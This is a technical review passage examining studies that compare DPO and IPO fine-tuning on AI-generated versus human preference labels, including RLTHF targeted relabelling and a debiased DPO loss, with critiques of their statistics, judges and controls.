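DPO on AI labels did better than DPO on human labels in all 11 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because every student on a dataset learned from the same two sets of labels, but random variation in training would rarely give such a consistent result. Tuning does not explain the result either. With OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF, DPO on AI labels led at all five values of beta tested, from 0.05 to 0.5, and both methods did best at 0.1.

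The result is less consistent across different splits of the data. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits and got averages of 4.81 for the AI arm and 4.67 for the human arm. They report "variances" of 0.12 and 0.14. If these are variances, the 0.14 difference in averages has a standard error of 0.23. If they are actually standard deviations, the standard error is 0.08. Either way, the difference is not statistically significant, assuming the two arms' results are independent.

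GPT-4 also compared the two arms on 100 random HH-RLHF test prompts for each of five students, and its verdicts were close to even for all five. No people judged the responses. If the gold scores work like Bradley-Terry rewards, a lead of 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, which a sample of 100 prompts could easily fail to show. But Mistral 7B's lead of 0.71 corresponds to about 67%, which should probably have shown up in GPT-4's verdicts. The gold reward model may therefore overstate the AI arm's advantage.

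### An AI labeller that learned from people

OPT-125M learned from human labels before labelling new pairs, so its labels are not independent of human judgement. In the main HH-RLHF experiment, it trained on about 50,000 human labels, as many as DPO on human labels used, so the experiment saved no human labelling.

Smaller training sets for the labeller are more relevant to cost:

| Share of pairs with human labels for the labeller | AI arm | Human arm |
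|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

DPO on AI labels beat DPO on human labels only when at least a quarter of the pairs were used to train the labeller. But about 6,250 human labels, one sixteenth of the total, were enough for it to nearly match DPO on human labels, according to the gold reward model. This is the study's most useful result for a developer. It shows that AI labelling can reduce the number of human labels needed, but not how well it works without any.

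Tao and Li also tested GPT-4 as a labeller, using the prompt that Lee and colleagues recommend. They did not train it on HH-RLHF's human labels, so of their labellers it is the closest to AI feedback in the usual sense. OPT-1.3B scored 4.52 with GPT-4's labels, slightly below the 4.63 it scored with human labels. It scored 4.78 with labels from another copy of OPT-1.3B and 4.91 with labels from Llama 3 8B, but Tao and Li had first trained both of those labellers on the human labels.

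The scores do not establish the paper's conclusion that a small model trained for the task can be a better labeller than a much stronger model that is only prompted. Two other small labellers, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, gave scores of 4.55 and 4.87, so replacing one small labeller with another changed the score as much as replacing GPT-4 with OPT-125M.

The judge may also be biased towards some labellers. According to the appendix, the gold reward model for HH-RLHF is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the Unified-Feedback collection, but the paper does not list its contents. If the collection includes HH-RLHF's human labels, the judge probably favours the human arm and every arm whose labeller was trained on those labels. That would disadvantage GPT-4's labels and make OPT-125M's lead over the human arm more convincing. The lead is less convincing if the collection consists mostly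 of AI labels.

Two other reward models gave broadly the same result on HH-RLHF. RM-Mistral-7B scored the AI arm 0.59 to 0.96 higher than the human arm for all four OPT students. A smaller DeBERTa model, whose scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.79, scored the AI arm 0.01 lower for OPT-1.3B and 0.02 to 0.07 higher for the other three. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one reward model, but it could still come from a preference that all three share.

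### Why labels that contradicted people still seemed to work

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but Galatolo and Beloucif cite agreement of about 63% between people on HH-RLHF. Tao and Li then trained OPT-1.3B on different parts of the AI labels, and on human labels with random errors at the same rate.

| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 4.84 |
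| Only those that matched the human labels | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradicted the human labels | 4.01 |
| Human labels with 39.4% flipped at random | 3.91 |
| Only the unflipped labels from that set | 4.57 |
| Only the flipped labels from that set | 1.53 |
| None (the untuned model) | 2.23 |

Training only on labels that contradicted people gave a score of 4.01, an improvement of 1.79 over the model before any fine-tuning. Each student first went through SFT on the responses its labels marked as chosen, which alone could account for much of the gain. The paper gives no score for the model after SFT and before DPO, so it is unclear whether DPO on the contradictory labels helped, hurt or did nothing.

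Reversing a random set of human labels gave 1.53, worse than no training. Reversing the same number of labels, but only those on which OPT-125M and people disagreed, gave 4.01, so these disagreements were not a random sample of pairs.

Most of the pairs on which OPT-125M and the human label disagreed seem to have been close calls. On these pairs, the gold reward model scored the response that people chose only 0.36 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 2.27 points higher on the pairs where OPT-125M and the human label agreed. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to choose between the same two responses ten times, for 100 pairs of each kind. Its more common answer made up 84% of its choices on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed ones. Ten coin flips would average about 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

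Random flips also reverse the clear cases, which explains why OPT-125M's labels did much better than labels with random errors at the same agreement rate. If the errors had been random, compensating for them would have taken about 22 times as many labels, according to the formula for close preferences.

Tao and Li's further explanation is that the human labels are unreliable and the small model, OPT-125M, sometimes improves on them. Where the two disagreed, the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time, and GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 46%. By these measures, the human labels were often wrong on the disputed pairs, though OPT-125M's were wrong slightly more often. Across all pairs, the gap in gold reward between chosen and rejected responses was larger with the human labels (1.52) than with OPT-125M's (1.23), even though the gold reward model gave the model trained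 on human labels a lower score.

OPT-125M's consistency might resolve this contradiction. Training on many people's choices may have averaged out their individual quirks, as it seems to have done for the reward model in Buyl and colleagues' study.

### Different SFT models in the two arms

The other possible explanation is SFT. The AI arm's SFT model trained on the responses OPT-125M chose, and the human arm's trained on the responses people chose, so the arms already differed before DPO began.

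Tao and Li ran one experiment that removes this difference by starting both arms from the same model. They applied DPO directly to the untuned OPT-1.3B, which scored 3.83 with OPT-125M's labels and 3.77 with human labels. This comparison is the closest to a tie, with the AI arm's lead down from 0.21 to 0.06. But the scores vary so much between data splits that neither lead is reliable, and the drop could also be chance.

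### A repeat with mixed results

A later study tested the same method on more models. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small labellers on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and used the other 70% to train the students. One group of students labelled those pairs with the method of Tao and Li, and another used the human labels. A third used AI labels with a weight for the labeller's confidence:

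$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeller's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is 0 if the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. It multiplies the pair's DPO loss, so pairs with similar scores have little effect on training.

The table shows how often a reward model rated a trained student's response better than its SFT model's, averaged over four student sizes from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

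| Dataset and students | Human labels | AI labels | AI labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen 2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| TL;DR, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

With ordinary DPO, results from AI and human labels were within about one point of each other in three of the four rows. In the fourth, TL;DR with OPT students, human labels did better at every student size, by 1 to 9 points. Tao and Li had found AI labels ahead at every size with the same labeller, students, beta and reward model. The later study used a smaller share of human labels for the labeller and trained the students for five epochs instead of one, so which labels do better on summaries may depend on those choices.

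The baselines also complicate the comparison, because in both studies each arm's SFT model trained on its own labeller's chosen responses. If Afzali and colleagues compared each student with its own SFT model, as their description suggests, an arm could look better because its starting model was worse. Comparing the students directly with each other would have avoided this.

Every result comes from a single training run, and the paper reports some of them inconsistently. For OPT-1.3B trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, one table gives 71.5% and another gives 64.4% for what seems to be the same condition. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures are 71.1% and 61.8%. These discrepancies are larger than most of the gaps between results for human and AI labels.

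On HH-RLHF, the small OPT and Qwen labellers trained with the earlier method matched the human labels only 52.1% and 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Some of the pairs have a clearly better response, so close calls alone cannot explain agreement that low. Yet students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on human ones. As with the Chatbot Arena pairs, the evaluation may not have been able to detect good labels. A run with random labels would have shown whether it could.

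The confidence-weighted AI labels did better than human labels in all four rows, but this comparison changed the weighting as well as the labeller. Afzali and colleagues also trained a better labeller for this method, which matched the human labels on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. Without weights, its labels again did about as well as human labels. Averaged over the harmless, helpful and combined data, AI labels scored 66.7% and human labels 65.7% with OPT-1.3B, and 60.8% and 60.4% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the labeller was most confident raised the AI-label scores to 70.0% with OPT-1.3B and 66.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

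The gain therefore came mostly from down-weighting uncertain pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit from leaving out near-ties, without changing the labeller. A fair test would apply the same weights to DPO on human labels, or train it on the same confident 30% of pairs. Without that test, the result supports the weighting method but does not show that AI labels are better than human ones.

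The paper's averages across datasets also include UltraFeedback, where the "Human" column contains GPT-4's labels. Only the HH-RLHF and TL;DR results compare human labels with AI labels.

The result may also depend on whether a model or a person judges the replies. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, a user asks how to keep a nature journal. The reward model gave 15.44 to a short list of suggestions and −7.88 to a reply that asked what kind of journal the user wanted. In two of the five disputed pairs that Tao and Li print, the person chose a reply that asked a question, while OPT-125M chose one that answered. If training on AI labels makes a model ask fewer questions, reward models may score it higher whether or not users prefer it. Neither study counted the questions or asked people to compare the two arms.

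### Large AI leads with IPO

Galatolo and Beloucif found the largest leads for labels produced by a model, but they used IPO rather than DPO. Their labeller was the simple classifier trained on 500 human labels. On HH-RLHF, with Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, three of the five students did better with the classifier's labels than with the original human ones. Qwen 3 14B won 84.6% of comparisons and lost 14.0%, and Llama 3.2 1B won 60.8% and lost 7.4%. Gemma 3 4B won 21%, lost 6% and tied the rest, but at least one of the two Gemma models sometimes produced garbled text.

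People judged only one of the IPO students, Llama 3.2 3B. The human labels won by 44.8% to 34.4% when Qwen 2.5 14B was the judge, but the classifier's labels won by 76.2% to 19.0% when people judged. The paper describes the human and automated results as consistent, but they disagree for this student. The human evaluation spread about 250 judgements over six match-ups, so the human result for this student rests on roughly 40 comparisons.

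These IPO runs all used a beta of 0.1, which was not tuned separately for each set of labels. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, IPO at the same beta left both models far below their starting score, and tuning raised the score of the model trained on human labels from 5.484 to 7.113. Noisier labels may do less damage at a poor setting because they push the model less consistently in any direction.

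## Where have human labels done better, and how many were needed to close the gap?

Human labels did better than AI labels in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly aimed at combining the two. The study used DPO to train Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 93,000 from TL;DR. People and GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, and all runs on a given dataset started from the same SFT model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts. Xu and colleagues chose a judge from another company because a GPT model might favour models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

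On HH-RLHF, the win rate over the SFT model was 55.7% with human labels and 49.2% with GPT-4o labels, so DPO on the AI labels did not improve the model. On TL;DR, the win rates were 60.2% with human labels, 59.2% with GPT-4o labels and 56.4% with labels from the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two win rates has a margin of about 2.2 points if they are independent. The 6.5-point gap on HH-RLHF is far larger than that margin, while the one-point gap on TL;DR is well within it. If training varies as much between seeds as assumed earlier, the margin grows to about 4.7 points, which the HH-RLHF gap would still exceed but GPT-4o mini's 3.8-point deficit on TL;DR would not.

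### A reward model changed a quarter of the human labels

According to the appendix, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used these edited labels in the human arm and treated them as the truth in all their experiments.

After this step, every label matches the reward model's preference. The human arm therefore learned from a reward model that had learned from people, and that kind of labeller ought to be tested in a separate third arm. Xu and colleagues made the change because their method looks for pairs that the AI labeller got wrong, and mistakes in the crowd labels tend to turn up among the same pairs.

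They also ran DPO on the original labels, which allows a fairer comparison. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the relabelled data.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF, accuracy | HH-RLHF, win rate | TL;DR, accuracy | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 75% | 51.0% | 80% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 49.2% | 78.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.1% | – | 73.2% | 56.4% |
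| Relabelled human labels | 100% | 55.7% | 100% | 60.2% |

With the original labels, the human lead falls to 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on TL;DR, both within the margin of error. The implied head-to-head win rate on HH-RLHF drops from 56.5% to about 52%. GPT-4o matched the relabelled data almost exactly as often as the original human labels did, so by this study's own standard, GPT-4o and the crowd workers were about equally good labellers. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the human figures come from training pairs and the GPT-4o figures from test pairs, but they fit the win rates well.

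The relabelling also explains why the paper's best reward models matched about 90% of the test labels, since a reward model can learn to predict labels from another reward model more easily than labels from a crowd of people. The reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels stayed below 80%.

So the large human lead on HH-RLHF mostly reflects the advantage of cleaned labels over raw ones. A developer who already has human labels could clean them in the same way, but cleaning AI labels might not help as much. When Xu and colleagues ran their whole procedure on GPT-4o mini's labels without any human corrections, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. The procedure should have reduced random errors, so the remaining disagreements were probably systematic.

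### Why was the gap larger for dialogue?

Agreement rates do not explain why the gap was larger on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR. GPT-4o disagreed with the relabelled data on 25% of HH-RLHF pairs and 21% of TL;DR pairs, yet the gap was 6.5 points on HH-RLHF and one point on TL;DR. GPT-4o mini disagreed on about 27% of TL;DR pairs, more than GPT-4o did on HH-RLHF, but its gap was only 3.8 points.

Most of the extra gap comes from the relabelling, which raised the win rate of the model trained on human labels by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR. HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with, so there was more noise to remove.

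The SFT models may explain some of the rest. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on the responses people had chosen, so both arms had learned from human labels before DPO began. DPO on the same labels then had little to add, which would explain a win rate of only 51.0%. GPT-4o's labels partly contradicted what the model had just learned. For summaries, the SFT model learned from human-written summaries, not from the preference pairs.

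Beta was also lower for dialogue (0.1) than for summaries (0.5), and a lower beta lets the model follow bad labels further. The paper lists one value per dataset and no separate search for each set of labels, so a different beta might have improved the model trained on GPT-4o's labels for HH-RLHF.

GPT-4o also had clearer instructions for summaries than for dialogue. The summary prompt listed six criteria in order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post. The dialogue prompt asked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness without ranking them, though these can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Xu and colleagues did little to tune either prompt because they wanted to imitate a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data it is not allowed to read.

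That is also where we would most expect people to do better, since only the customer's own experts know what a good answer looks like. But the tests used two public datasets that require fairly ordinary judgements, so they provide little evidence about specialist work.

The results on TL;DR suggest that the win rate depends more on which pairs a labeller gets wrong than on how many. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o raised accuracy by 5.6 points and the win rate by 2.8. Switching from GPT-4o to the relabelled data raised accuracy by another 21 points but the win rate by only one. GPT-4o's remaining disagreements may have been mostly close calls, while GPT-4o mini also got some clear cases wrong.

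### Sending people the pairs that the AI probably got wrong

RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, though DPO does the final training. Its purpose is to find the AI labeller's mistakes without checking every pair. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, trains on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both responses in every pair. The program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and sorts the pairs by this difference.
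4. At the bottom of the list are pairs where the reward model strongly contradicts the label it trained on. The program reverses the most extreme of these without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above them, 4% of the quarter in each round.
5. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on AI-labelled pairs from the top of the list. It leaves out many of the uncertain pairs in between.
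6. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the full dataset, and DPO trains on those labels.

The sorting works because a reward model learns the patterns that most labels follow, so labels that break them stand out. The model gives a label a 98% chance of being right if the chosen response scores four points higher than the rejected one, and a 12% chance if it scores two points lower.

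A consistent bias would escape this check. If the AI labeller always picks the longer response, the reward model learns that rule and scores long responses highly, which puts the labeller's mistakes at the top of the list, among the pairs rated safest. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. A sample of about 160 pairs would reveal a labeller that had badly misunderstood the task, but a bias that affected one pair in twenty would be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

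Each round uses human labels for 1% of the full dataset. Xu and colleagues stopped at 6% for HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% for TL;DR (about 6,500 pairs). They compared the result with a control in which humans labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF, starting from GPT-4o | TL;DR, starting from GPT-4o | TL;DR, starting from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
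| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human (relabelled) | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labels more than closed the gap in every column, whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini provided the initial labels. At Lee and colleagues' estimated prices, human labels for all of HH-RLHF would cost about $108,000. Labelling a quarter of the pairs with GPT-4o and 9,700 with humans would cost about $9,000, plus the computing time for the reward models.

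However, the "human" corrections came from the relabelled dataset, where a reward model gave perfectly consistent answers, and no new people took part. Real annotators would often disagree about these pairs, which are the hardest in the collection, and the method repeats each of their answers four times in training. Xu and colleagues argue that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes, which is plausible but untested here. The 6% to 7% figure is best read as a lower limit on the human labels needed.

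It is at least similar to the roughly 6,250 human labels that Tao and Li's small labeller needed. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) also directs extra feedback to selected question-answer pairs, those on which the reward model and the model in training conflict.

### Why did the mixture beat full human labelling?

RLTHF beat the all-human run by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and by 2.1 and 2.2 points on TL;DR. Each lead is about the size of the margin of error from prompt sampling alone, so the effect may be small or absent. All three comparisons favour RLTHF, although the two on TL;DR share a baseline.

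The random-label control is a reason to be cautious about differences of this size. On HH-RLHF, about three quarters of GPT-4o's labels were already right, so human labels on a random 6% of pairs changed only about 1.5% of the dataset. The win rate still rose by 3.3 points, half the gain from correcting every label. A gain proportional to the number of corrections would have been about 0.4 points. The most likely explanation is that two DPO runs can differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to their labels.

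If RLTHF's lead is real, it must come from the tenth or so of labels that differ from the human ones, not from better agreement with people. The all-human labels match the reference by definition, while the reward model that produced the RLTHF labels matched it on 89.6% of HH-RLHF test pairs and 88.0% of TL;DR test pairs.

Xu and colleagues credit the filtering in step 5. A reward model trained without the uncertain pairs learns from cleaner examples, so it labels the full dataset better than one trained on every pair. The filtering affects only the reward model's training data, and DPO uses the full dataset in both runs. Their relabelling supports this explanation, since replacing the original human labels with a reward model's preferences had already raised the win rate by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF. A second, better-filtered reward model might add a little more.

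Another possible explanation is that the final labels kept some of GPT-4o's preferences and that the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shares them. Shared preferences cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4o's labels did badly on their own with this judge, but they could matter on pairs where the reference labels were doubtful. Human judges could settle this, but the study had none. Applying the same filtering and relabelling to a fully human-labelled dataset would also help. If that run matched RLTHF, the advantage would come from the cleaning rather than from mixing human and AI labels.

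Choosing the right pairs for people to label was not enough alone. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but removed the filtering and repetition.

| Version, after five rounds | Reward-model accuracy, HH-RLHF | Reward-model accuracy, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Filtering without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels without filtering or repetition | 75.8% | 76.0% |
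| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Neither part achieved much alone. By the fifth round, people had labelled 20% of the pairs in the quarter, but the AI labeller's mistakes on the other pairs outweighed the human labels. This may be why Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from simply pooling human and AI labels. The random control in RLTHF pooled them in much the same way, so its low win rates reflect the lack of filtering and relabelling as well as the random choice of pairs.

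### The effort behind a human label

Evidence from reward models suggests that the advantage of human labels depends on how people produce them. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, Liu and colleagues tested several ways of checking preference pairs before adding them to a reward model's training data. They measured the reward model's average benchmark score and did not use DPO. When language models alone checked the new pairs, the score rose by 0.1 points. When people checked them, it rose by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled recovered 0.9 points.

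A separate test varied the help annotators received. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs, and the starting score was 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes from a language model on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

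The three sets gave scores up to 0.6 points apart before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people could be chance. It is also close to the 0.1-point gain from language models. The large gain came from people who looked things up, ran code through an assistant and followed written rules. That is a good reason to pay for careful annotation, but it is not evidence that a person's unaided preference is better than a language model's.

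### Subtracting the AI labeller's bias from the DPO loss

RLTHF tries to repair individual labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, leave the labels alone and correct the loss. Their method, debiased DPO, is the training counterpart of the correction for a cheap judge described earlier. People label a small sample of pairs that the AI has also labelled, and the difference between the two losses on that sample estimates the AI labeller's bias. Training then minimises

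$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI only}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

There are $N$ pairs with only an AI label and $n$ pairs with both an AI label and a human label. For pair $i$, the AI label is $\hat z_i$, the human label is $z_i$, and $\ell_i(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with label $z$. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of responses, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both sets.

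The bracket is zero if the two labels agree. If they disagree, it equals $m_i$, the margin in favour of the response the person chose. The correction therefore rewards the model for raising this margin on pairs where the labels disagree.

In the earlier example, people choose the shorter response 70% of the time in a class of pairs, and the AI labeller chooses it 30% of the time. If the model gives the shorter response the same margin $m$ in every pair in that class, the estimated bias is $0.4m$.

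| Margin for the shorter response | Loss on AI labels | Estimated bias | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 0.611 | −0.340 | 0.951 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +0.85 | 0.951 | +0.340 | 0.611 |

Training on the AI labels alone would move the margin to −0.85, which favours longer responses. The corrected loss is lowest at +0.85, the margin that training on human labels would produce. Unlike losses designed for random flips, the corrected loss can reverse a systematic bias, because the sample of human labels shows the bias's direction.

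The correction adds uncertainty from the human sample. If that sample contains 100 pairs of this class and the labellers choose independently within the class, the estimated 40-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Using only the 100 human labels, the developer could estimate the share of people who prefer the shorter response with a margin of about 9 points. For a labeller this biased, the correction therefore gives a less precise estimate than discarding the AI labels.

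With very few human labels, the correction can fail completely. If 10 pairs happened to suggest an 80-point difference, the corrected share of people who prefer the shorter response would be 110%. The loss would then keep falling as the margin grew, so training would never reach a minimum.

Xia and colleagues prove that debiased DPO loses less quality as both sets of labels grow. The part of their bound that depends on the human sample size $n$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree, so a more accurate AI labeller reduces the number of human labels needed. But the bound leaves out constants. As with the judge correction, the full version beats human labels alone only when the two labellers disagree on less than about 25% of pairs. Many of the AI labellers in earlier comparisons were near or above that limit.

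The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The human labels are the standard, so the method would faithfully reproduce any mistakes that people share.
- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model is flexible enough to represent them. The rewards stay within fixed limits, which rules out the runaway loss.
- The two sets of responses overlap enough for the weights to stay moderate. This is demanding for long texts. If one model gives every token 5% more probability than the other, the ratio for a 100-token response is already about 130. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing the human sample at random from the AI-labelled pairs.

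### How well did the correction work?

Xia and colleagues compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on reference labels for every pair. They trained GPT-Neo 125M to continue film reviews positively, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to summarise TL;DR posts and to answer single questions from HH-RLHF. The last row of the table gives results for the HH-RLHF task with a different pair of labellers.

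| Task | Source of the reference labels | Judge | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o mini | Sentiment classifier | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | GPT-4o mini | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3 1.7B as the AI labeller | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

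The win rates are against the SFT model for film reviews and against dataset responses for the other tasks. The summary and dialogue figures come from nearly deterministic sampling. With more random sampling, debiased DPO was slightly ahead of the all-reference run on summaries (63.9% versus 62.1%) and level with it on dialogue.

None of these experiments compares a real AI labeller with people. In the first three rows, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by reversing a random 40% of the reference labels, then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. The method is meant to remove systematic bias, but random flips are only noise. The researchers also did not test losses designed for random flips, which would have been the natural baselines.

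No control run trained DPO on only the 20% of pairs with reference labels. With a 40% flip rate, it takes about 25 noisy labels to match one clean label when preferences are close. The noisy 80% of the dataset then carries about as much information as clean labels on 3% of it, so nearly all of the information is in the other 20%. Debiased DPO may have done well mainly because it relied on those pairs, and a developer might have matched it by discarding the rest.

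Ordinary DPO also had a disadvantage that tuning might have reduced. About 32% of the labels in the mixture were wrong, which shrinks the target margin in training. A response that 90% of people prefer would get a target margin of about 0.6 instead of 2.2. A smaller beta would have let the model move further from its starting point, but every method ran with default settings.

The last row is more realistic because its wrong labels came from a model, Qwen3 1.7B, instead of random flips. Qwen3 1.7B agreed with the larger Qwen3 30B on 62% of pairs. In this test, debiased DPO closed about 60% of the gap between the mixed-label and all-reference runs, compared with about 90% in the random-flip tests on summaries and dialogue. The same model supplied the reference labels and judged the results, which favours whichever run followed those labels most closely.

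Xia and colleagues also developed a version for IPO that compares new responses during training. In one test on summaries, gpt-oss-20b was both the reference labeller and the judge, and the AI labeller agreed with it on 78% of pairs. The win rate was 77.6% without the correction and 79.0% with it, against 84.3% when all labels came from the reference. Giving the reference-labelled pairs extra weight raised the win rate to 82.4%. This was a larger gain than the correction had produced, which again suggests that part of the benefit comes from weighting the better labels more heavily.

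Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, found a similar result for image generators. Models trained with human labels on a quarter of 5,000 pairs and corrected AI labels on the rest scored about as well on automatic metrics as models trained with all human labels. They also ran the missing control, which used only the human-labelled quarter. On one model, the PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, was 21.76 with that quarter alone, 21.91 with the corrected mixture and 21.88 with all human labels.

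### Random or targeted human labels?

Debiased DPO and RLTHF need human labels on different pairs. Debiased DPO uses the human sample to estimate how the AI labeller errs across the whole dataset, so the sample has to be random. RLTHF deliberately selects pairs that the AI labeller is likely to have got wrong. If the AI labeller were wrong on 25% of all pairs but on 60% of the pairs RLTHF sends to people, using those targeted labels in the debiased loss would make the estimated error rate 2.4 times the true rate, and the correction would be too large.

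Weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection would fix this only if every pair had some chance of going to a person, and under RLTHF most pairs have none. A developer with a budget for 10,000 human labels could spend the first 1,000 on random pairs. These labels would measure the agreement rate to within about three points and show whether the disputed pairs share a feature, such as length, that RLTHF's ranking could miss. If the labeller consistently favours one kind of response, the remaining 9,000 labels should also go to random pairs, where they can correct that bias. If its mistakes seem scattered, targeting will find more of them with the same budget.
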